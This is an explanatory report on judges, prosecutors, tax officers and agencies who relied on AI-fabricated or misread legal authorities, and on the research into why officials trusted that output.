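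According to FindLaw, Fivehouse noticed that the brief "did not read like the sources it cited". He told the court that the brief contained false quotations and misrepresented several rulings. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) goes through the errors one by one. Renfer had quoted the phrases "mere allegations" and "must have considered" from an appeal ruling that contains neither. He had cited page 296 of another ruling, which ends on page 295. The three rulings the court discusses in detail are real, so checking only that they existed would not have revealed the errors.

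Renfer first called the error "clerical", the word Wingate had used for the mistakes in his Mississippi order, and said he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft. At a hearing on 10 March 2026 he read out a statement taking responsibility, again without mentioning AI. He admitted using it only when the judge, Robert Numbers, started asking about each false citation. He said he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The head of his office said this was the first he had heard of it.

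Renfer said he had not meant to mislead anyone, because he had intended to check the text. Numbers rejected this excuse because Renfer had chosen to use the tool and told his assistant to file the result, and by then any lawyer could have foreseen that AI might invent legal authority. Numbers also held Renfer's silence about AI against him. He thought that excusing a failure to check would encourage careless use and leave courts unable to prevent it.

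Judge Numbers limited the penalty to a public reprimand because Renfer had already lost his job. He had told the hearing that he was leaving, and the office fired him the next day, according to Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* (2026). Numbers issued the reprimand in late April and a version correcting a typing error on 7 May.

Numbers also noted that the legal arguments in Renfer's filings were valid. The false quotations had only made them look better supported than they were. That is a milder problem than in the Michigan case, where a false citation supported a rule that could have prevented a judge from reviewing a man's detention.

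Izzeddin Ahmed Abdulghaffar Daghra filed a habeas corpus petition in May 2026 while in Immigration and Customs Enforcement detention, according to Law&Crime's *Nonexistent case law*. Government lawyers argued that district judges have no power to review an immigration judge's refusal to release someone on bond. They cited *Taylor v. Hott*, supposedly a 2018 decision by the federal appeals court that covers Michigan.

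UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes how the judge looked for *Taylor* and found a commercial arbitration case at that page. In July the judge concluded that AI had "likely" produced the citation, but imposed no sanctions. Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up* called this "a little slap on the wrist" and argued that a false citation is worse when someone's freedom depends on it.

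### When the government makes the error

People can lose their freedom because of a government lawyer's false citation. Kjoller and Daghra were both in custody when prosecutors or government lawyers cited nonexistent cases against them. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association told CalMatters that citing a fake case to keep someone in custody "has serious implications for that defendant and their family". Private disputes can also be serious, as in *H. C. v. Contreras*, where an invented case helped defeat a mother's request to protect her son.

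The government's opponents also tend to have less time and money to check its citations. Kjoller's lawyers wrote that the county's public defender handles most of the county's criminal cases on less than half the district attorney's budget. The public defender had help from Civil Rights Corps, and Fivehouse had legal training, but many people in jail have no such help or training.

Confirming that a cited case is fake can take a lot of work. In 2025 a lawyer for the city of Honolulu cited a fake case called *Chun v. Employees' Retirement System* to stop a jury from hearing claims that police had arrested sober people for drunk driving. Civil Beat reports that a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union could not find the case under the citation given. She then checked printed volumes in the state's law library and found several real cases of that name, none of them about jury trials.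 The city withdrew the argument but blamed drafting errors and denied that AI was involved.

Judges may also trust government lawyers more than private ones. Santina and colleagues argue that courts often defer to powerful prosecutors' offices, so busy judges will rely on whatever those offices file. The presumption of regularity does not require this reliance, because it covers official acts, and a prosecutor's brief is one side's argument, which the judge is supposed to test.

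*Payne* is the best example of a judge relying on a prosecutor's work, but it is not clear that trust in prosecutors was the reason. The trial judge in *Shahid v. Esaam* apparently signed a private divorce lawyer's draft that cited invented cases, and Scott may simply have treated Leslie's draft as judges often treat proposed orders. Peterson has said that false citations do "relatively minimal" harm "so long as judges read the cases that are cited to them", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026). It would have helped Payne if Scott had read the cited cases, but a judge's reading would not have spared Kjoller's lawyers the months they spent trying to get the false brief withdrawn.

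A government office can also repeat a mistake across many cases, because its lawyers handle similar motions and reuse each other's text. Maxwell's briefs for McGrath and Mosley contained nearly identical errors. Punishing one lawyer does not correct the other briefs, so it matters whether courts hold the office responsible too. Georgia's judges admonished the whole office, over the objections of two fellow judges. Judge Numbers punished only Renfer, whose superiors had ordered extra training and told staff to check every quotation themselves. In Nevada County, the referee may have to decide whether Maxwell's supervisors encouraged her to use AI and then delayed the corrections.

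Penalties have varied even among publicly paid lawyers. Government Technology reported that a federal judge in Sacramento fined a public defender $1,500 in 2025 for citing a nonexistent case and refusing to admit that it was more than a minor error. Renfer and Leslie were not fined, but Renfer lost his job and Leslie was suspended from the state's highest court. The government lawyers in Michigan received only a warning.

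## 2024–2026: Tax offices and other agencies that acted on invented or misread rules

Unlike prosecutors and government lawyers, a tax or customs officer can act on invented law without first persuading a judge. The same official can find the facts, decide what the law requires and send the demand. The recipient can pay, comply, use whatever appeal the agency offers, or sue.

Supreme Court Observer's *When an AI hallucination enters an executive order* explains that Indian customs officers themselves decide whether to confiscate goods and impose penalties, and must offer a hearing if the person asks for one. The officers belong to the executive branch but do a judge's job, which Indian lawyers call "quasi-judicial" work. They must give reasons for their decisions, and an officer who can't find enough precedents can ask a chatbot for more.

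### KMG Wires

KMG Wires, an Indian company, declared an income of 30.9 million rupees for the 2023–24 assessment year. In March 2025 the National Faceless Assessment Centre, which handles tax files electronically, without in-person meetings, raised the figure to 279.1 million (about $3.2 million) and issued a tax demand. TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces in full the Bombay High Court's judgment of 6 October 2025, which gives these income figures but not the amount of tax.

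Two additions account for the whole increase. For one, the officer disallowed 21.6 million rupees of purchases, mainly on the claim that the supplier had not answered an official notice. The supplier had in fact confirmed the sales almost three weeks before the assessment and sent about 100 pages of invoices and other papers.

The other addition, 226.6 million rupees, concerned loans from the company's directors. Indian law can treat unexplained money in a company's books as taxable income. The officer used the highest balance of the loans during the year, which included what the company already owed on the first day. If directors had lent a company 200 million rupees in earlier years and 20 million in the current one, this method would count 220 million as income instead of 20 million.

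The officer cited three court decisions to justify counting the opening balance, but none of them exists. The company's lawyer told the judges that several high courts, including their own, had ruled the opposite way. If so, a search for real precedents would have turned up rulings against the method.

The tax department's lawyer conceded that nobody could find the three decisions. The tax office had issued a correction two weeks before the ruling but still defended the tax. The judges wrote that the tax office had to show where the decisions came from, but it never explained this. They seem to have assumed that AI was responsible. They wrote that people tend to rely on what such systems return, but that an official deciding a case must cross-check the results, which are "not to be blindly relied upon". ThePrint described the decisions as AI-generated, but the tax office had admitted only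 to an error.

The judges cancelled the assessment, the tax demand and a notice proposing a penalty. They ordered a fresh assessment by 31 December 2025, after a new notice and a personal hearing, and took no view on whether the company owed the tax. They also required the tax office to give KMG Wires at least seven days to respond to any precedent the office meant to rely on, so the company can look up the cases before the decision, as an opposing lawyer could in a lawsuit.

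The invented decisions were only one reason for the ruling. The officer had also ignored the supplier's reply, given no warning before making the addition for the loans, and never shown how the figure was calculated. The judges did not say whether the false citations would have been enough on their own.

### Other decisions that courts cancelled or suspended

India's Supreme Court settled that point in its July 2026 ruling on the Mumbai insolvency order, and two months later it applied the same rule to a customs officer. In October 2025, two days after the KMG Wires judgment, an additional commissioner of customs in Surat imposed a penalty of 4.25 billion rupees (about $48 million) on Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya. The officer accused him of declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown to pay a lower tariff.

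Gadiya told the Supreme Court that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles in the penalty order. Datta (2026) wrote in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* that the judges had checked each one and found that some cases did not exist or had fake citations, while others were real but did not support the officer's argument. The government's lawyer did not contest this. The judges cancelled the penalty without considering whether Gadiya had misdeclared the diamonds, and ordered a different officer of the same rank to decide the case again.

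The Gujarat High Court had upheld this penalty in January 2026. It is unclear whether Gadiya had questioned the citations there.

The same high court dealt differently with false citations that August, in a dispute over India's goods and services tax (GST). Thyagarajan, in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*, reported that a state tax officer admitted using AI to draft an order against a firm called Faiz Enterprise. The officer apologised for citing nonexistent and irrelevant judgments and blamed his inexperience, as he was still on probation. The court cancelled the order and the appeal proceedings that followed, according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026). The court also warned that officers who broke the state's new instructions on AI would be in contempt.

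Also in August, about six weeks after the Supreme Court had demanded "zero tolerance" for fake precedents, a customs commissioner cited two fake Supreme Court judgments against the company Quanta Logistics. Quanta asked the customs department for copies but received none. Joshi's *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* reports that the department then agreed to drop the order and reconsider the case. Quanta's lawyer suspected AI, but because the two sides had agreed, the Bombay High Court did not need to decide where the judgments came from.

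The evidence is thinner for a GST order against Marhabba Overseas. According to a tax officer's article on the website TaxGuru, the Gujarat High Court suspended the order in early 2026 because of incorrect, nonexistent or irrelevant citations from an AI tool. The suspension was to last until the court could decide the case.

Careless AI use does not always involve false law. A GST notice from Amritsar still included an AI tool's suggestions for improving it, according to Bar and Bench's *P&H High Court sets aside GST notice which contained AI suggestions*. As with the drafting note left in the *Buckeye Trust* order, it seems nobody had read the final version closely.

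Officials can also write badly reasoned decisions without a chatbot. Dey (2026), in *CBIC issues GST clarifications to curb disputes, tighten adjudication*, reported the Indian government's complaint that some GST orders are vague or ignore taxpayers' evidence. In KMG Wires, the officer also missed a reply that was already in the tax office's files, which checking every citation would not have fixed.

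In *MS J M JAIN PROP SH JEETMAL CHORARIA versus UNION OF INDIA*, which cites KMG Wires, the Delhi High Court called on tax departments to verify all judgments before they issue notices or finalise assessments. Checking at this stage matters because many recipients may never reach a court.

### New York City's chatbot

An agency can also give the public false rules without deciding anyone's case. In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners look up city regulations. The news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that it confidently misstated the law.

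The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists some of the errors. The chatbot told businesses that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, although a 2020 city law requires them to accept it. It suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

The city left the chatbot online (Offenhartz, *New York City’s AI chatbot*, 2024). Mayor Eric Adams admitted that it had problems but argued that it needed real-world use to improve (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). The city added a warning not to treat the answers "as legal or professional advice". It later improved some answers and apparently limited which questions the chatbot would accept.

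The warning left business owners to check the law themselves, which the chatbot was supposed to spare them. It also did not protect other people affected by a wrong answer. Unlike a company that receives a false tax demand, a restaurant owner who is told that taking waiters' tips is legal has no reason to challenge the answer, and the waiters who lose the money may never learn where the idea came from. It is unclear how many businesses, if any, followed the false advice.

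In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. He was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap, and a member of his transition team had seen news coverage of the chatbot. The city took it down by 4 February, nearly two years after the first reports of false answers. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a much larger overhaul of the city's digital services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the programme was poorly managed.

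### Models that read and draft regulations

US federal officials have used language models to review regulations. In July 2025 The Guardian's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations* (2025) described a tool from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The tool was meant to go through 200,000 regulations and select those that the law no longer required. DOGE wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026.

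The tool has to compare a regulation with the statute behind it. If it misreads the statute, officials could delete a rule that Congress required, and people could lose a protection they are entitled to. This differs from the harm of a chatbot's invented case, which can seem to give an agency a power it lacks.

TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that staff used the tool on 1,083 sections of rules at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks. One HUD employee said it had made several errors.

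More details came out through a records request. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes a presentation about SweetREX, apparently the same tool. SweetREX recommends keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers then review the suggestions, and agency staff make the final decision.

But the instructions told reviewers to treat proposed eliminations as "the default case". Reviewers who disagreed had to say so in a spreadsheet and give a reason. This makes it easier to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject it, especially for someone with hundreds of rules to review. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents whether HUD had written or repealed any rule on the tool's advice. HUD's public list of its AI uses does not include the tool.

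The Transportation Department planned to use AI to write new rules. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft them, ProPublica reported the next month. The presenter typed in a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned regulation. One employee recalled that the draft seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself.

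The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted complete drafts within 30 days. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. "We want good enough." The presenter was not very worried about invented material, because staff would check the drafts. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

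The only documented errors in the two projects are those the HUD employee complained about and the incomplete demonstration draft. Much of the rest is prediction. The presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work. Mike Horton, the department's former acting head of AI, warned that "people are going to get hurt". A staff member told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, but the rule had not yet been published. Neither ProPublica nor FedScoop identified a regulation in force that contained invented or misread law.

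Proposed federal regulations normally go out for public comment, so outsiders can catch an error before the rule takes effect. That is a better check than KMG Wires had. But an error that survives would be harder to spot later, because an official who looks up a regulation based on a misread statute will find that the regulation exists.

### Why outsiders see so few agency errors

KMG Wires and Gadiya both had large sums at stake and lawyers to argue for them. Someone with a small tax bill or a refused permit may decide that an appeal would cost more than it could save.

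There is no opposing party, so usually nobody else will check the citations for them. Agencies generally do not publish their reasons for individual tax assessments, so another taxpayer assessed by the same officer would not know about the invented decisions in KMG Wires.

Even a challenge may not make the error public. KMG Wires had also filed an appeal within the tax system, and the department argued that the company should finish that appeal before going to court. If the judges had agreed, the false decisions might never have appeared in a published judgment. The tax office could also have quietly removed them earlier. Agencies are right to fix their own mistakes, but outsiders can't count errors that are corrected quietly.

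Published rulings can be easy to miss too. TaxHeal's headline on KMG Wires mentions the ignored reply and the lack of a hearing, but not AI or nonexistent decisions. Charlotin's database would not include a ruling that cancelled a similar assessment because evidence was ignored, if the ruling did not discuss AI.

These cases do not show that agencies often cite false law. An agency may have no court rulings against it because it never cites false law or because nobody checks its citations. The number of Indian cases also depends on how readily India's high courts hear challenges to tax and customs orders, so it is a poor measure of how careful Indian officers are. An agency could get a much better estimate of how often it cites false law by looking up every authority cited in a random sample of its own decisions.

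## Why officials believed the output

A quick search would have exposed most of the invented law that officials signed or sent out. The table lists fifteen cases, with the check that should have caught each error and how that check failed. Few of the people involved have explained what they did, so several entries in the fourth column are inferences.

| Case | Where the false authority arose | Check | How it failed | Who caught the error |
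|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acre ruling | Judge's adviser | Judge's review | Assumed done | Losing side |
| *Buckeye Trust* | Unknown | Second member's signature | Skipped | Apparently the tribunal |
| *Shahid* | Winner's lawyer | Judge's reading of the order | Skipped | Losing side, on appeal |
| *Campos and Munoz* | Reddit article | Opposing lawyer | Assumed done | Opposing side, a year later |
| *Contreras* | Winner's brief | Opponent's objection | Warning ignored | Opponent, before the ruling |
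| CorMedix opinion | Judge's intern | Review in chambers | Skipped | Losing side |
| Mississippi order | Judge's law clerk | Review in chambers | Skipped | Both sides |
| Vijayawada order | Judge | No second reader | Absent | Losing side |
| Montreal award | Arbitrator | No second reader | Absent | Losing side |
| Mumbai insolvency order | Tribunal, according to the bank | Appeal tribunal | Skipped | Losing side, at the Supreme Court |
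| Hadera response | Police | Unknown | Unknown | Suspect's lawyer |
| *Payne* | Prosecutor | Judge's reading of the order | Skipped | State supreme court |
| Kjoller answer | Prosecutor | Supervisors | Failed despite a warning | Defence |
| *Fivehouse* | Prosecutor | Prosecutor's own proofreading | Skipped | Opponent without a lawyer |
| KMG Wires assessment | Tax officer | No outside reader | Absent | Apparently the company |

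A party to the dispute found the error in thirteen of the fifteen cases, all except *Buckeye Trust* and *Payne*. It was usually the party that stood to lose by the error. Offices seem to be bad at catching their own errors, but probably not as bad as the table suggests, because a clerk who deletes a fake case from a draft leaves no public record.

Seven checks failed because someone skipped them. In three more cases, nobody except the author had to read the decision before it went out. A skipped check is often hard to tell from one that a person thought a colleague had done, because in both cases nobody opened the source.

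### A judge who was persuaded

Michael Wilner, the retired magistrate judge who almost put false citations into an order, has given a rare first-hand account of believing them. He was serving as special master, a temporary official who handles part of a lawsuit, in Jacquelyn Lacey's case against the insurer State Farm. He had to decide whether State Farm could keep some of its internal notes secret as legal advice.

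Lacey's lawyers sent him a ten-page brief on 14 April 2025. It quoted a real 1985 ruling, *National Steel Products*, as holding that such notes are confidential only if a lawyer wrote or requested them, but the quotation does not appear in the ruling. It also cited a nonexistent case, *Booth v. Allstate*, dated 1989, for the rule that an insurer cannot use confidentiality to hide evidence of bad faith.

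In his order penalising the lawyers, C.D. Cal. (2025), Wilner wrote that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities and looked them up "to learn more about them". So he opened Westlaw out of interest rather than suspicion, because the passages supported Lacey so strongly. A judge who found them just as convincing but had no time to look them up might well have relied on them.

Wilner emailed the lawyers that afternoon about the two authorities he could not find. Two hours later they thanked him and sent a new version without the two authorities, but it still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. He learned about those errors and the use of AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way.

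Wilner also had less help than usual, because both sides had filed their briefs at the same time and State Farm's lawyers had no chance to check Lacey's citations before he read them. The invented passages were plausible because they "weren't too far off the mark" as statements of the law. Wilner rejected their closeness to real law as an excuse, but it helps explain why he believed them.

He had more time than most judges have, because the court had appointed him largely to settle this one dispute over confidentiality. His fees for dealing with the false citations came to about $26,100.

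### Why a citation looks checked

Lawyers used to get the volume, page and year of a case from a law report or database, or from someone who had used one. A precise citation was therefore fairly good evidence that somebody had looked at the case. A quotation was better evidence, because a writer who uses quotation marks claims to have copied the words from the source. A language model can produce citations and quotations without consulting a source, but readers still tend to treat them as signs of research.

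Officials may notice that a citation has details without reading them. The Vijayawada judge cited a ruling dated 1071, and the ruling in *Contreras* placed a 2005 case in a series of reports that began in 2016.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how much citations affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some participants saw answers without citations, while others saw answers with one or five numbered links. For some of those who saw links, the researchers had replaced the real sources with random ones taken from other people's questions.

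People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations increased trust more. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%, and moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking.

Those who did check reported less trust, but it is unclear whether checking made them doubtful or doubtful people were more likely to check. The participants were members of the public who were paid two dollars to ask whatever they liked, and a judge has much stronger reasons to check. But some legal professionals also rely on the presence of citations. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), a US federal judge described a law clerk who "only uses AI that cites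 its sources" and treats it like an eager law graduate. That rule is sensible if the clerk opens the sources, but otherwise the citations may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

The way AI systems write may also have led officials to believe them. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that expressive, human-sounding language leads users to give these systems more credit than they deserve, and that marketing makes this worse. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain every case. The KMG Wires officer needed three citations, and a list without any prose would have been enough.

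### Automation bias

Automation bias could explain some of the skipped checks. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps, a federal benefit with complicated rules. They had about four years' experience on average.

Each of the 125 participants answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw suggestions from a chatbot. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong.

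| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot raised the average score, because many of these questions were too hard for caseworkers alone. But on the questions that the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many caseworkers apparently abandoned correct answers they would have given on their own.

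Caseworkers also rejected correct advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying it. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply defer to the machine. The caseworkers seem to have had trouble telling whether the chatbot's answers were right.

The researchers asked caseworkers not to use outside tools, so the experiment measured what they believed but not whether they would have checked. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises two earlier experiments that come closer to measuring whether people check. In one, people who had AI help with medical questions checked facts significantly less and did worse. In the other, people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low.

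*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people reviewed legal papers better with AI. A default judgment is a ruling for one side because the other never responded. The researchers trained 66 law students to review debt collection cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Half the reviews used an AI assistant that judged whether each legal requirement was met and pointed to the passages it relied on.

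Students who used the assistant were 6% more accurate and spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. They caught most of its mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a case that unaided students had judged correctly. The gains from following correct advice outweighed the errors from following wrong advice.

This assistant's output was unusually easy to check. Its software searched the case file for each quotation and discarded any it could not find, and the reviewer could see the passage highlighted on the original page. By contrast, a judge who has a list of precedents from a chatbot has to look up each case in another source.

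Several experiments with older kinds of algorithm found no automation bias in public-sector decisions. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and a later round with civil servants gave the same result. In one round, however, participants accepted predictions of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

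Officials can also use algorithms well. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, covering 4,681 observations, in which child protection workers decided which reports to investigate. When the workers had an algorithm's support, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The trial did not test what happens when a tool invents its evidence.

*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) concludes that street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public, trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. This explanation fits the court cases better. In most cases in the table, the false authority probably did not have to change anyone's mind. The KMG Wires officer cited invented decisions for a method that raised the tax bill. The errors in the CorMedix opinion all helped the side that won. The Vijayawada judge cited four fake rulings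 for a conclusion that the high court later thought was right.

An official who already believes a rule is correct has little reason to look up a case cited to support it. The caseworker and teacher experiments mostly tested advice that conflicts with what people know or can see, so they may underestimate how easily an official accepts a fake precedent for a familiar rule.

### When every signer relies on the last

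The false citations in Lacey's brief passed through two law firms. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used several AI tools to write an outline and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who put its research into the brief. They did not know he had used AI and did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before the brief went to Wilner, who called the episode "a collective debacle".

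Each lawyer could have had reason to think someone else would check the cases. A lawyer who writes an outline may expect the brief's drafters to verify it, and the drafters may expect an experienced colleague to send them real cases. Judges who receive a brief from two firms can reasonably think that several people have read it.

Suppose a draft containing one fake case goes to three people, each of whom looks up half the citations at random. The fake gets past all three one time in eight. But if the second and third look up nothing because they assume the first has checked the citations, the fake gets through half the time. The next reader sees the same three names either way and cannot tell how much anyone checked.

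Hidden AI use makes this worse, because people check for the mistakes they expect from whoever they think did the work. An experienced judge knows that a law clerk may misread a precedent or miss a more recent one. Clerks very rarely make up a case with a volume and page number, so a reviewer might check the argument but not whether the case exists. Neals's staff were in that position when his intern used ChatGPT without telling anyone.

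Several judges told Jaitley and colleagues that they did not know whether or how people in their chambers used AI. One had learned about the risk by accident, when a law clerk who had written a memo for the judge asked an AI tool, out of curiosity, to write one on the same question. The AI's memo cited eleven cases, ten of which were fake.

### Workload, training and access

In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed their survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in their study, and 112 answered. Just over 60% of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30% for judges and 40% for others in their chambers.

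Some of the judges may have used AI research tools without thinking of them as AI. About 38% said they had never used any of the tools listed in the survey, which included the AI features in Westlaw and Lexis. But when asked how they used AI, 51% said they did not use it in their work.

Many judges had received little guidance. About 45% said the court administration had not offered AI training, and another 16% were not sure. Of the 39% who remembered an offer, nearly three-quarters had attended. A third of judges allowed AI in their chambers, a fifth formally banned it, 18% discouraged it without a formal ban, and about a quarter had no official policy. The few others had nobody working in their chambers.

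The survey had a 22% response rate, so its results may not represent all federal judges. Judges who use AI a lot may have been keener to answer, or more reluctant to admit how much they use it. Only six appeal judges replied. The survey also did not test whether trained judges catch more false citations.

Workload gives judges and their staff a more direct reason to skip checks. In Los Angeles, court staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen requirements. The files average about 55 pages. Debtors respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so there is usually no opponent to point out a mistake.

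Federal courts have backlogs, partly because of a shortage of judges, according to Bloomberg Government. False citations add to the backlogs. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, found five nonexistent cases in one request and complained that he had to research lawyers' misuse of AI instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure".

But workload is also a convenient excuse. Rodrigues, the judge in Acre, blamed it for the false precedents in his ruling, but nobody has published evidence that he was busier than colleagues who avoided such mistakes. The Montreal arbitrator had one claim to decide after a half-day hearing, so a long queue of cases doesn't obviously explain his award, though he may have been busy with other work.

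The cost of legal research explains some lawyers' errors better than it explains judges'. Steven Schwartz had limited access to federal cases when he turned to ChatGPT in *Mata*, and the lawyer who defended the invented *Twigg* had no paid research service. Database fees are an obstacle for a small firm or a person without a lawyer. But Wilner and Wingate's staff had Westlaw. The Vijayawada judge was able to search official databases once the high court asked about her rulings. In Canada, anyone can search CanLII for free, but the Montreal arbitrator cited three court rulings that do not exist.

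### Ordinary carelessness

Officials signed documents without reading them properly long before chatbots, as the Harris County judges apparently did with prosecutors' findings in death penalty cases. Estimates of the error rate in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation decisions run from 20% to 40%. One view is that the failed checks in the table were already weak, and AI only changed what got through them. A judge who signed a lawyer's draft unread in 2015 was adopting real cases, perhaps badly described, but a judge who does the same now can adopt cases that do not exist.

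Worledge and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment:

- 4% had major defects, such as a claim filed too late, that should have prevented any judgment
- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount
- 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first

The researchers attributed this to a lack of time and did not suggest that the court's staff had trusted an AI tool. Most of these were failures to check evidence, not citations, so they are only a rough guide to how often a judge would miss a fake case. But they show how much a court can miss when it is short of time and rarely hears from the other side.

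The law students who worked without AI did better than the court had. They had up to ten minutes for each case and a checklist of requirements, and they rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects. The court had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests, although six had such defects. The comparison is imperfect because the students were in a study and had no backlog. It still suggests that time and a clear checklist make a large difference, even if attitudes to AI don't change.

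Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Schwartz tried to check whether *Varghese* was real, but he relied on ChatGPT to check its own output. The Vijayawada judge said she had believed that the rulings her AI tool displayed were genuine. Wilner was more careful than most readers and was still persuaded at first. Neither carelessness nor trust in AI easily explains what the judge did in *Contreras*, because the mother's lawyer had already reported the fake case and nobody has shown that the judge used AI.

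Haste and faith in the tool often both play a part. In *Fivehouse*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina found that after using AI on the brief, Renfer "failed to verify the accuracy of its contents." His panic over a lost draft sounds more like haste than faith in the tool. But faith may have played a part too, since we don't know whether he would have checked a junior colleague's rushed draft more or less carefully.

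An experiment could help distinguish automation bias from ordinary carelessness. Researchers could give judges' clerks the same draft ruling containing several false citations, telling half that a colleague wrote it and half that an AI tool did. If both groups missed the same number, carelessness would be the better explanation. If the AI group missed more, that would be evidence of automation bias. The AI group might instead miss fewer, because most legal professionals have now heard of invented cases. The teacher experiments made a similar comparison and found no difference between algorithmic and human advice, which favours carelessness. However, those participants weighed a prediction against other evidence, which is quite different from reading four pages of confidently written legal argument.

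A study could also vary how much time clerks have to check the output. If clerks with an hour found nearly all the false citations and clerks with ten minutes found few, workload would matter more than trust. If the clerks with an hour didn't open the citations either, adding staff would not help much.

Old rulings could provide another test. Invented cases were very rare before chatbots, but lawyers and judges have always misdescribed real ones. Someone could take random samples of a court's rulings from 2019 and 2026 and look up every source cited. If the share of misrepresented authorities had barely changed, the court's checks were probably no worse than before, and the invented cases would be a new kind of error that those checks were already too weak to catch. A sharp rise would suggest either that people check less when a machine has done the research, or that drafts now contain so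 many more errors that the same amount of checking misses more of them. To tell which, the court would also need to know which sources its staff had opened, and it might be able to learn this from their Westlaw search histories.

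## Checks and rules adopted since mid-2025

Most rules courts have adopted since mid-2025 apply to people who file papers. Judges and their staff have mainly received advice, although the false citations in the CorMedix, Vijayawada and Montreal rulings came from the decision-maker or someone in their office.

### Guidance for judges and court staff

The US federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all judges, their staff and other court employees on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate took their faulty rulings off the docket. According to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to Grassley, the guidance recommends that users independently verify everything an AI tool produces and consider disclosing that they used it, and cautions them against letting the tool decide cases. But the guidance consists of "general, non-technical suggestions", and the letter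 does not mention anyone who checks whether judges follow them.

The courts have not published the guidance. By September 2026, the 24-member task force behind it had identified more than 60 issues to study and prepared 30 recommendations, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. More guidance could follow within a year.

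Grassley had asked for firmer action in a speech reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. He told every federal judge to adopt formal measures and warned that Congress would step in if the courts did not fix the problem. He pointed out that the parties in both faulty rulings had the money and lawyers to push back. He feared that if a poor person had received such an order, "the truth may never have come to light".

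Formal federal rules on false citations do not seem close. In October 2025 the committees on civil, criminal, appellate and bankruptcy procedure had no AI proposals before them. The one proposal the judiciary had published concerned machine-generated evidence. By autumn 2026 officials were "inching toward mothballing" a prominent AI rulemaking project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Critics worried about the burden on lawyers, and there was no agreement on how to define AI.

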